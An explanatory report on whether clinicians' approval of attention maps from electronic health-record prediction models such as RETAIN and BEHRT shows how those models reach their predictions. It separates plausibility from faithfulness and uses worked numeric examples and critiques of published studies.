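# Clinical expert review of attention maps from health-record models: what it can and cannot show about how the model reasons

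## Health records as sequences, and the two questions about an explanation

Clinical expert review of attention maps is used to check models that predict illness from health records. The model takes a patient's electronic record and outputs a probability, such as the probability that the patient will develop heart failure. An attention map marks the parts of the record that carried the most weight at one step of the calculation, and a clinician judges whether those parts make medical sense. Developers often treat the clinician's approval as evidence that the model reasons soundly. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the marked parts make medical sense and whether the model relied on them, two questions that are easy to confuse.

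### One patient, three visits

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or general practice keeps on each patient. Much of it consists of codes, which are standard labels for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests. A visit is one dated encounter with the health service and holds one or more codes. Here is the record of an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman.

| Visit | Codes |
|---|---|
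| 4 March 2021 | high blood pressure; amlodipine (a blood-pressure drug) |
| 18 October 2022 | type 2 diabetes; metformin (a diabetes drug) |
| 9 May 2023 | breathlessness; furosemide (a drug that clears excess fluid) |

To make a health record readable for a model, a programmer puts its codes in date order and marks where each visit ends. The result is structured like a text. *BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2020), for example, treated each diagnosis as a word, each visit as a sentence and the whole history as a document.

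The model replaces each code with a list of numbers, called its representation. During training, developers run the model on many past patients whose later history they know, and an algorithm changes these numbers and every other adjustable value in the model to bring its predictions closer to what happened. The changes depend only on the size of the error, not on medical reasons. For the invented patient, the trained model combines her six representations step by step into a single output, such as a 0.30 probability that a doctor will diagnose heart failure within a year.

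Heart failure is a typical target. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 such models and found that predicting heart failure was the second most common task, after predicting the diagnoses of the next visit. Of the 84 models, 47 were recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary. Another 22 were transformers, which compare all the entries with one another at once.

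Real records are much longer than the invented one. The data used for *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), an early attention model for health records, averaged 54 visits per patient and about three codes per visit. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes American hospital records in which the median patient has 337 tokens (a token is one unit of a model's input, such as a code or a time gap) and the longest record in the training data has 221,352. A clinician can read six codes at a glance and check any highlight against the whole record. In a record with thousands of entries, the highlights also determine where the clinician looks.

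What an attention map can highlight depends on how the developers split the record into tokens. A raised blood glucose result can enter the model as one token that joins the test to its value, or as two tokens, one for the test and one for "high". With two tokens, a map could highlight "high" alone, which means nothing until the reader finds the test it belongs to. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, compared the two designs on 74 prediction tasks at a children's hospital, and the joined design predicted better on 73 of them.

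### What an attention weight is

The model has to combine many representations into one. A plain average would give each of the three visits a weight of one third. Attention instead uses weights that the model computes for each patient. A trained component gives every visit a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers are the attention weights. The model multiplies each visit's representation by its weight and adds up the results. If the weights are 0.10 for the 2021 visit, 0.20 for 2022 and 0.70 for 2023, then the 2023 visit, with breathlessness and furosemide, gets seven times the weight of the 2021 visit, with high blood pressure.

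An attention map shows these weights over the record, usually with a darker colour for a larger weight. The darkest codes or visits are the highlights. Drawing the map doesn't change the model's calculation, but the style of display can affect how helpful people find the weights. The user study *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) tested this with a model that sorted biomedical documents. Participants did not find the weights particularly helpful as explanations, and their judgments of helpfulness varied with the style of display.

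The weights in a set sum to one whatever the record contains. If all three visits had been for a sprained ankle, one visit would still be shaded darkest unless the model split the weights evenly. A large weight is therefore large only relative to the rest of the same record. Many models also compute more than one set of weights. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a transformer trained on the histories of about 400,000 British volunteers. The model has twelve layers with twelve attention heads in each, and every head computes its own weights. Anyone drawing an attention map has to choose which of the 144 sets to show, or how to average them.

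### Why developers hoped attention would open the black box

A deep learning model computes a prediction through so many multiplications and additions that nobody can follow them by reading, which is why people call it a black box. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, call this opacity a key obstacle to clinical use, since errors can have serious consequences and a clinician must decide whether to accept a prediction before acting on it. Older methods such as logistic regression produce a readable list of risk factors but often predict less well.

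Choi and colleagues proposed RETAIN as a way to avoid that trade-off. They reported accuracy comparable to that of a recurrent network, and they designed the attention to imitate a doctor who works back through the chart from the present and pauses at the key risk factors. Attention was also convenient because the weights are already part of the model's calculation, so developers need no separate procedure to estimate them.

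Recent work still expresses this hope. *HyMaTE* (2025) presents the case of an 82-year-old man who died in intensive care. The model's attention weights were high at the times of certain blood-pressure readings, and the paper offers this kind of analysis as a way to understand how the model makes decisions. Jin and colleagues had called reading high weight as high importance the "naive" interpretation. They cautioned against it in medicine because models often compute attention over representations that already blend several inputs. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) states that researchers often claim attention is interpretable, and that the best way to interpret clinical models is still unclear.

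In this report, a model's "reasoning" means only how it turns its inputs into its output: which codes change the probability, by how much, and in what combination. The term does not imply that the model thinks.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and cause

Suppose a finer map, with a weight for each code, shows furosemide as the darkest entry. A cardiologist asked whether furosemide is medically related to heart failure would say yes, because doctors prescribe it to clear the fluid that builds up when the heart pumps poorly. In saying so, the cardiologist is judging the explanation's *plausibility*, which is how far it agrees with what a knowledgeable person finds sensible.

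Whether the model used the furosemide code to reach 0.30 is a question of *faithfulness*, which is how far the explanation reflects what the model relied on. The cardiologist's answer does not settle this. Without the code, the probability might drop to 0.12, or it might stay at 0.30 because the code added nothing to what the model got from the breathlessness.

Furosemide does not cause heart failure. The doctor prescribed it because the patient already had signs of excess fluid. So a highlighted code can be medically relevant even if it doesn't cause the disease and we don't know whether the model relied on it.

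Only plausibility and faithfulness are properties of an explanation. Causation concerns what happens in patients, and a model can predict well from factors that don't cause the outcome. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality*, describe causal research as answering "what if" questions about treatment. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* describes the aim of prediction as identifying who will develop an outcome, whether or not the predictors cause it. This difference matters when a model's inputs include treatments. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, on sepsis in intensive care, found that explanations often picked out clinically plausible predictors. It warned that some of these, such as mechanical ventilation or the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure, may reflect how ill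 the patient already was.

Simulated data allow a more direct check, because researchers build in the causes. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* ran this check on SHAP, a widely used attribution method that scores each input's importance to one prediction. SHAP identified simple causal patterns well but became less accurate as the patterns grew more complex. The model itself may have used the wrong variables, in which case a faithful explanation would report them, so this result does not show that SHAP is unfaithful.

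An explanation can be faithful to the model but medically odd. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate in people whose history contained any other hospital data as in people whose history contained none. Some of this difference may be real, since people with hospital histories are often sicker. But the researchers judged that some such associations were artefacts of the dataset, which lacked hospital records for some participants and periods. An explanation that gave "has a hospital record" as the reason for a high prediction would describe the model accurately and usefully expose a fault, though a clinician could reasonably object to it.

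### Why human judgement cannot measure faithfulness

An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model is dangerous. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about models of language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. The judge is worse off with a convincing but wrong explanation than with one that looks strange, because nothing prompts a second look. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often fail to say whether they are evaluating how convincing an explanation is or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and sometimes conflate the two.

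Their guideline is that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They argue that a person would have to know the model's calculation to tell whether an explanation matches it, and would then have no need of the explanation. People must therefore be comparing the explanation with their own idea of what a sensible model would do. Answer keys written by experts fail for the same reason. They fail most clearly when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should show the mistake, and it would score worse against the key for doing so.

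This argument needs qualifying, because people can know a model to different degrees. An engineer who had run one on thousands of altered records might well spot an unfaithful map, but would be relying on the test runs rather than the look of the map. A clinician who sees only the record, the prediction and the highlights has no such runs. If all three stayed the same but a different model had reached the prediction by another route, the clinician would have no reason to change their verdict on the map. The verdict alone therefore cannot show how the model reached its prediction.

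Measuring whether people perform better with an explanation also doesn't show whether it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others, and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

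An unfavourable review is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) scored explanations of heart-tracing models by their overlap with the regions that diagnostic guidelines name, and it states that the score measures clinical plausibility, not faithfulness. It adds that a low score could mean either that the model ignored those regions or that the explanation method failed to show the model using them.

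Some recent papers are less careful. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to imitate a health-record model, used SHAP to find the entries that mattered most to the imitation, and counted how many were on lists of clinically validated predictors. The share was 31 percent for long hospital stays and 27 percent for transfer to intensive care. They took the match as evidence that validated events primarily drive the model's predictions. But the count measures plausibility, which was fairly low, since about seven in ten entries were not on the lists. Heart rate and blood pressure were the most common matches, and hospital staff record them so often that even a random selection of entries would include many of them.

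Faithfulness can still be measured. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a claim that some inputs mattered more to the model than others. A researcher can test that claim on the model, for example by erasing the marked inputs and seeing whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies what it explains, so they want faithfulness judged by degree, as sufficient for a particular task or kind of input. Clinical researchers have taken up the distinction, and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies it to predictions about dementia. Researchers have been slower to agree on how to measure faithfulness, which the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls an open validation problem.

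There are several kinds of evidence about attention maps. The model's formulas show what a weight contributes to a prediction, and expert reviews show how clinicians judge the highlights. Interventions such as altering the model's weights, retraining it or removing codes from the record provide evidence about what it used. Experiments with clinicians measure how explanations affect their decisions, and some studies combine expert review with tests of the model.

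## What an attention weight contributes to a prediction

An attention weight's effect on the prediction depends on the numbers the model multiplies it by, and an attention map does not show those numbers. RETAIN's calculation is short enough to work through in full, so it is the clearest example of what a weight of 0.7 can mean.

### From codes to a probability in RETAIN

RETAIN starts with a table, $W_{emb}$, that holds one column of numbers for each code. To represent a visit, the model adds up the columns of that visit's codes:

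$$v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a list with a 1 for every code present at visit $j$ and a 0 for every other code. The embedding step is linear, so a visit with only breathlessness and furosemide is represented by the sum of those two codes' columns. Codes from other visits do not affect this sum.

Next come the visit weights. A recurrent network reads the visits backwards, from the latest to the earliest, and gives each one a raw score $e_j$. Softmax is the formula that turns these scores into attention weights:

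$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_i \exp(e_i)}$$

Another recurrent network processes the visits in the same order and produces $\beta_j$, a list with one number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of the embedding. Beta can therefore shrink a coordinate, set it to zero or reverse its sign, whereas alpha can only scale the visit as a whole. Choi and colleagues call the betas variable-level attention weights, though they need not be positive or sum to one.

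The model then forms a weighted sum over the visits, in which $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry:

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j$$

Finally, the model multiplies $c$ by a trained list of numbers $W$ and adds a constant $b$. When predicting heart failure, it then uses the sigmoid function to convert the result into a probability.

RETAIN is unusual in using its recurrent networks only to compute the weights. In an ordinary recurrent model with attention, the network produces the representations, so the entry for the latest visit already contains traces of the earlier ones. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) point out in *What went wrong and when?* that the attention weights of such a model therefore cannot be attributed directly to individual observations. Choi and colleagues wanted beta because a visit often holds several codes, which a single weight per visit cannot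 separate. Beta did not make the model more accurate, since a version with visit weights alone ranked patients by risk about as well (0.872 against 0.871, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

### The contribution score

Everything in RETAIN between the embedding and the sigmoid is a weighted sum, so Choi and colleagues could rearrange it into one term per code. The contribution score of code $k$ at visit $j$ is

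$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\,W(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k])\,x_{j,k}$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column for that code. Add up the scores of all the codes, add $b$, and the total is exactly the number that goes into the sigmoid. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020), which adapts RETAIN to forecasting blood glucose, calls this structure "almost-linear". There $x_{j,k}$ is a measurement and not a 0 or 1, so its size enters the score too.

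Choi and colleagues write that alpha alone shows "which visit is influential in prediction but not why". Every code at a visit shares the same alpha, so the differences between codes come from beta, the embedding and $W$. If the invented patient's May 2023 visit has a weight of 0.70, that weight applies to both breathlessness and furosemide, even if one raises the output and the other lowers it.

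The visit with the largest alpha may contribute nothing to the prediction, so alpha alone does not reliably show which visits contributed. Choi and colleagues nevertheless call it straightforward to find the contributing visits by looking for the largest alpha.

### A visit with the largest weight and no contribution

Suppose a patient has two visits, visit 1 followed by visit 2. Both visits contain the same single code, with embedding (1, 1). Let $W$ be (1, −1) and $b$ be 0, so that the output before the sigmoid is the first coordinate of the weighted sum minus the second.

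Visit 1 has an alpha of 0.7 and a beta of (0.5, 0.5). Beta times the embedding is (0.5, 0.5), multiplying by $W$ gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the contribution is 0.7 × 0 = 0. Visit 2 has an alpha of 0.3 and a beta of (0.8, −0.2). The same steps give 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and a contribution of 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3. The output is therefore 0.3, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.57. An attention map would shade visit 1 darker, although all of the output comes from visit 2.

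Deleting visit 1 raises visit 2's alpha from 0.3 to 1, because the weights must sum to one. The output rises from 0.3 to 1.0 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.73.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Contribution score | 0 | +0.3 |
| Change in output if someone deletes the visit | +0.7 | −0.3 |

This arithmetic assumes that deleting one visit leaves the remaining visit's beta and raw score unchanged. That is realistic when visit 1 is deleted, at least in the basic version of RETAIN, which ignores dates, because the networks read backwards and reach visit 2 before visit 1. If visit 2 were deleted instead, the networks would compute a new beta for visit 1, and the true change could differ from −0.3.

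The weight, the score and the deletion give different results for visit 1 because they measure different things. The contribution score divides up the output while holding alpha and beta at their current values. Choi and colleagues do this deliberately, treating both as the fixed attention of a doctor. But alpha and beta depend on the record. Visit 1 takes 70 percent of the weight even though it adds nothing to the sum, which leaves less weight for visit 2. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' demonstration with a heart-failure patient, adding two drug codes changed the contributions of diagnoses already in the record.

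A general rule follows. Write $u_j$ for the value of visit $j$ before weighting, that is $W(\beta_j \odot v_j)$, and $s$ for the output with $b$ at 0. If the other visits keep their betas and raw scores, deleting visit $j$ changes the output by

$$\frac{\alpha_j\,(s - u_j)}{1 - \alpha_j}$$

For visit 1 this is 0.7 × (0.3 − 0) / 0.3 = 0.7. The direction of the change depends on whether the visit's value is below or above the patient's weighted average, not on whether it is positive. If visit 1 had a value of 0.2 instead of 0, its contribution score would be +0.14 and the output would be 0.44, but deleting the visit would still raise the output to 1.0. A clinician would therefore be wrong to read +0.14 as meaning that the model would give a lower risk without this visit.

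Deleting positions one at a time can also miss ones that matter. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three positions whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If the raw score of either position with value 1 is cancelled, the softmax shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if both are cancelled. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and observed it in all the language models they examined. It seems likely to occur with health records, because a symptom and the drug a doctor prescribes for it can carry much the same information, so removing them one at a time could suggest that neither mattered.

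So there is no single correct number for "how much visit 1 mattered". Still, contribution scores are a better guide than the weights alone to what went into a RETAIN prediction. The visualisation tool *RetainVis* (2018) scores a visit by adding up the contributions of its codes. In the worked example, the visits score 0 and 0.3, which reverses their order by alpha. The scores add up exactly to the output only when the output is a plain weighted sum. *RASPER* (2026) uses RETAIN to turn coded records into a representation of the patient for outcome prediction, and any further nonlinear step would mean that the scores no longer add up to the final output. *RASPER* describes the visit weights as capturing the "relative importance" of the visits, although Choi and colleagues had warned ten years earlier that alpha was only part of the explanation.

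Tonekaboni and colleagues tested RETAIN's importance scores on simulated data. They generated three series of measurements with random spikes and switched the outcome to 1 at the first spike in one particular series, so a good explanation should mark that spike. They then measured how well each method ranked important points above unimportant ones, where guessing would score 0.5. RETAIN scored 0.249, while seven other methods scored between 0.926 and 0.968. The comparison is not quite even, because RETAIN's scores explain RETAIN itself, while the other methods explained a separate recurrent network that had learned the rule almost perfectly. RETAIN may have learned something else. Either way, its scores did not identify the spike that determined the outcome, even though their formula splits the model's output exactly.

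### Queries, keys and values

Within one attention head of a transformer, the model multiplies each token's representation by three trained tables to get three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update the furosemide position, the head compares furosemide's query with the key of every token. A closer match gives a higher raw score, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

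The subscript $i$ marks the position that the head is updating, $j$ the token that supplies information, and $d$ the length of the query. The update itself is a weighted sum of values. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the token's value after one more trained table. The weight is again only one of two factors. A large weight on a very short list $f(x_j)$, one whose numbers are all near zero, adds almost nothing.

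Kobayashi and colleagues found this effect when they ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. The marker that separates two paragraphs received very large weights, but its $f(x)$ was so small that it contributed little. Across the heads, the marker's $f(x)$ tended to be smaller where its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also discounted very common words, mainly through the size of $f(x)$, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the word's frequency rank, compared with 0.06 for the weights. They studied only text, but health-record models also have visit markers and very common entries such as heart rate. If such a model discounted them in the same way, a map of its weights would not show it.

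Different sets of weights can also produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 1, and so do weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a sequence has more tokens than a head's values have coordinates, infinitely many sets of weights usually give the same output. The values in a BERT head have 64 coordinates, and the median patient in the American hospital data described earlier has 337 tokens. When Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of BERT's weights that doesn't affect the output, the peak on the separator disappeared in the middle layers.

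*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this proof largely ignored the limited size of the keys. A head can produce only the weights that some queries and keys can generate, so fewer alternatives are available than the proof implies. The paper accepts that a trained model's weights may still not be unique as sequences grow longer, because some tokens become near-combinations of others. The model did compute the weights shown on an attention map, but in a long record some of the pattern may have had no effect on the prediction.

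### Why a late position no longer stands for one code

After each round of attention, the transformer adds the update to what each position already held (a residual connection). A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the results. From the second layer onwards, the "furosemide" position therefore holds information about furosemide mixed with information from other codes.

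Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information between tokens, using 408 texts that averaged 58 tokens. They estimated each original token's share of a position's content from how sensitive the position was to that token. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer and 10.7 percent after the last, where some other token had a larger share at 30 percent of positions. Most of the content at a last-layer position therefore typically came from other tokens, but the original token could still be identified. A simple trained conversion recovered it 93 percent of the time, and its 10.7 percent share was about six times an even share among 58 tokens.

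Many transformers add a summary token to the record and make the prediction from its final representation. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) describes averaging the last layer's weights over all heads as a common way to draw the attention map. If such a map shades furosemide darkest, the summary token drew heavily on the mixture at the furosemide position, which could be mostly information about breathlessness. Such a map also hides differences between individual heads and layers, which showed very different patterns for one patient with kidney cancer in the same paper.

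### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace last-layer weights back to the original tokens, which they called attention rollout. For each layer, average the weights over the heads to get a table $W_{att}$, in which each row shows where one position drew its information. To allow for the residual connection, mix this table half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a position keeping what it had:

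$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$$

Then multiply the tables of all the layers together, with the last layer on the left:

$$\text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The product multiplies the weights along each path from an original token to the final position, then adds the results across all paths.

A two-layer example shows how much this can matter. In layer 1, the furosemide position puts a weight of 0.8 on breathlessness and 0.2 on itself, while breathlessness and the summary token put all their weight on themselves. In layer 2, the summary token puts 0.9 on furosemide and 0.1 on breathlessness. A last-layer map therefore shows nine times as much weight on furosemide as on breathlessness. Rollout makes the two almost equal, giving furosemide 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and breathlessness 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.23, with the other half staying on the summary token.

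The result depends on the half-and-half mixture, which is a convention, not something measured from the model. Without the identity matrix, the same weights would give furosemide 0.18 and breathlessness 0.82, reversing their order. Rollout also leaves out the values and the small networks between the attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of exactly what happens to the model's internal representations.

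Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how far the prediction moved, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for last-layer weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, they compared the attention rankings with a different measure of importance and found almost no agreement for either method (0.09 and 0.13). They urge caution because of rollout's simplifying assumptions.

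In a transformer that can look only backwards, such as a generative health-record model, early tokens are visible to every later position and so collect more attention. Attention rollout inherits this bias unless the user corrects for it. The early tokens in a health record are the oldest entries, so an uncorrected map could make a patient's distant history look more important than it was.

### Weights without a sign

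Softmax produces only positive numbers, and they stay positive when rollout multiplies them together. Whether a code pushes the prediction up or down therefore depends on the other factors. In the RETAIN example, changing visit 1's beta to (0.5, −0.5) would make its contribution +0.7, and changing it to (−0.5, 0.5) would make it −0.7, with an attention weight of 0.7 in both cases. Jin and colleagues note that heat-maps from attribution methods usually use one colour for inputs that support the output and another for inputs that suppress it. An attention map can't separate the two this way because its weights are all positive.

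Attention weights don't show whether a token raised or lowered a prediction, which is easy to overlook when the highlighted tokens look sensible. *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) took the 15 tokens with the highest attention each time its model correctly forecast a diagnosis, and listed the most frequent ones as the key codes for that prediction. The list for heart failure included atrial fibrillation, fluid build-up and a drug for high blood pressure. A reader will probably assume that all of them made the model more likely to predict heart failure, but the drug might have made it less likely and still received the same attention.

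Raw attention weights and rollout also aren't specific to the outcome being explained. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, computer scientists who developed an alternative, observe that rollout gives the same result for a given input, whichever outcome the user wants to explain. If a model predicts heart failure and kidney failure from the same summary token, its rollout maps for the two diseases are identical.

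### Chefer's gradient-weighted attention

As a remedy, Chefer and colleagues proposed multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the chosen output would change if only that weight increased slightly. The gradient is positive if increasing the weight would raise the output and negative if it would lower it, and it differs from one outcome to another.

The simpler version comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For each layer they compute

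$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights of one head, $\nabla A$ their gradients for the chosen output, the plus sign means replacing negative numbers with zero, and the mean runs over the heads. Starting from $R = I$, they update $R$ to $R + \bar{A}R$ at each layer, which carries the scores back to the original tokens much as rollout does. The summary token's row of the final $R$ holds one score per token.

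An earlier and more elaborate version, from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, replaces the bare weight with a relevance value $R^A$:

$$\bar{A} = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot R^A)^+\big]$$

To get $R^A$, they distribute the output backwards through every part of the network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. Unlike rollout, this accounts for the values and the other networks. Multiplying the $\bar{A}$ of all the layers gives the final scores. People use Chefer's name for both the 2020 and 2021 versions. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, for instance, cites the 2020 paper but describes the method as gradient-weighted attention maps, which fits the 2021 formula better.

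In the RETAIN example, the core of the 2021 formula, gradient times weight, gives the same results as the contribution scores. The output is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0, so the gradient is 0 for visit 1's weight and 1.0 for visit 2's, and multiplying by the weights gives 0 and 0.3. This corrects the misleading attention weight of 0.7 for visit 1, but it has the same limitation as the contribution score. The gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, while in the model raising one weight lowers the others. Visit 1 therefore scores 0 even though deleting it would shift its weight to visit 2 and raise the output from 0.3 to 1.0.

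The finished map also does not show the sign of a code's contribution. The method discards negative terms, so a code that strongly lowers the predicted risk can end up with the same zero as an irrelevant one. If a model has a separate output for "no heart failure", a developer could run the method again with that output as the target. Because the method discards negative terms before it averages across heads, scores from different heads cannot offset each other. For example, if a code scores +0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another, the average is 0.15, not 0.

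The 2020 paper reports that the method clearly outperformed raw attention and rollout. Part of that evidence came from removing image regions and measuring how the prediction changed. For text, though, Chefer and colleagues used a benchmark that scores methods on how well they find the passage people had marked as the reason for a decision, so the text result measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. More relevant evidence for health records comes from *A Practical Guide*, which ranked the method first for faithfulness in removal tests on hospital data.

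## Studies in which clinicians reviewed the highlighted codes

A clinician reviewing highlights gets a record with some entries marked, or a list of the highest-scoring entries, and judges whether they fit the outcome without seeing how the scores were calculated. Such reviews range from developers reading the record of a patient they picked to panels of specialists rating randomly selected maps. The design matters because even plausibility is hard to measure well. Reviewers who helped build a model want it to succeed, and a hand-picked patient may be the one whose map came out best. The question can also be too easy, since most codes in a sick person's record have some link to the illness.

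### Developers reading patients they chose

Choi and colleagues assessed RETAIN's interpretability on one patient with heart failure, whom they chose from the test set (the patients held back from training). The patient first had skin problems (a skin disorder, a benign growth and an operation to remove a lesion), then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and was finally diagnosed with heart failure. They plotted every code's contribution score over time. The skin codes contributed little, "as expected", and the heart codes contributed a lot, so Choi and colleagues concluded that RETAIN "properly" attends to the codes related to heart failure.

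The expectation was Choi and colleagues' own, and the record made it easy to meet because its irrelevant codes all came early and its relevant codes all came late. They had designed RETAIN so that recent visits would tend to get more attention, and a model that favoured recent visits whatever they contained would have produced much the same plot. They partly ruled this out by feeding the visits to the model in reverse order. The heart codes, now the oldest, still raised the prediction, though by less, and the predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.09. This experiment is better evidence about the model than the original plot because it shows how the output changed when the input was changed.

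Choi and colleagues then added antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, which doctors prescribe for an irregular heartbeat, to the record from day 219 onwards. The predicted risk of heart failure (HF) fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. They wrote that this suggests "taking proper medications can help the patient in reducing their HF risk".

The lower predicted risk after these drugs were added to the invented patient's record does not show that they protect against heart failure. By the same reasoning, furosemide would cause heart failure if adding it raised her predicted risk. Only the model's input changed, and the model had learned from records in which doctors decided who got which drug. Its lower output suggests that, among otherwise similar records, those containing these drugs belonged less often to people who later developed heart failure. The drugs may be the reason, but patients on them may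 also see a cardiologist more often, or their doctors may have caught the rhythm problem early. Separating these explanations takes a trial, or an analysis that accounts for why only some patients got the drugs.

The figure of 0.2474 is also not the patient's actual chance of heart failure. Choi and colleagues built their dataset from 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without, selecting up to ten comparison patients for each case. This selection set the share with heart failure at about 12 percent, and the model's probabilities reflect that share unless someone corrects for it. A reader can easily miss all this because the conclusion sounds medically reasonable.

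Li and colleagues also used chosen examples to present the attention weights of BEHRT, a model they trained on the diagnoses of British patients. For each of two patients, they showed the same list of diagnoses in two columns. Selecting a diagnosis on the left shaded the diagnoses on the right by their attention weights in the model's last layer. In one patient, rheumatoid arthritis had strong links to disorders of the joint lining and of the places where tendons attach to bone, all recorded much later. Li and colleagues called this a great example of attention finding relationships between distant events.

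A rheumatologist would probably agree that these conditions belong together. But the map shows which entries the model drew on when it updated the arthritis position, and it includes no predicted disease, so a clinician's approval isn't evidence of why the model predicted any particular illness. The last-layer positions also mix information from across the record. Li and colleagues partly acknowledged this when they noted that a more precise label for each cell would be the disease in its context, such as the patient's age and the visit.

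Li and colleagues report a figure of 0.757 for agreement with a clinical researcher, but it evaluates BEHRT's disease embeddings, not its attention maps. An embedding is the list of 288 numbers by which BEHRT represents a disease. The model learned the embeddings by filling in hidden diagnoses, before it was trained to predict future ones. For each of the 87 diseases that occurred in at least 1 percent of patients, Li and colleagues compared the ten diseases whose embeddings were most similar to its own with neighbours that the researcher provided. These neighbours are the same for every patient. The figure indicates that BEHRT places related diseases near one another, and it does not depend on whether the attention maps look plausible.

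Li and colleagues also describe the figure of 0.757 in two ways that are not equivalent. They first call it the overlap with the researcher's neighbours, and then the share of the model's neighbourhoods that the researcher considered clinically valid. Matching a list that an expert wrote independently is much harder than getting an expert to approve an existing list, because an expert who is shown a code they would never have thought of may still find a reason for it.

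### Experts who can correct the model until they agree

Medical experts had a larger role in *RetainVis*. They co-authored the paper, discussed the design with the computer scientists every week, and led the choice of research questions. The tool displays the contribution scores of a modified RETAIN model, which the team trained on Korean health-insurance records. To check the model, the team summed each code's scores across all patients who developed heart failure and reviewed whether general medical knowledge supported the codes with the highest totals.

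High blood pressure, ischaemic heart disease and the heart drug bisoprolol all ranked high, and the team found a medical reason for each. For codes with a less direct connection, the team relied on assumptions. They presumed that disease of the brain's blood vessels ranked high because high blood pressure is common in both that disease and heart failure, and assumed that amlodipine ranked high because doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure. These explanations may well be right, but the team looked for them after seeing the ranking and had not written down beforehand which codes would count against the model. A knowledgeable person could probably link almost any common code among people with heart failure to the heart, blood pressure or age.

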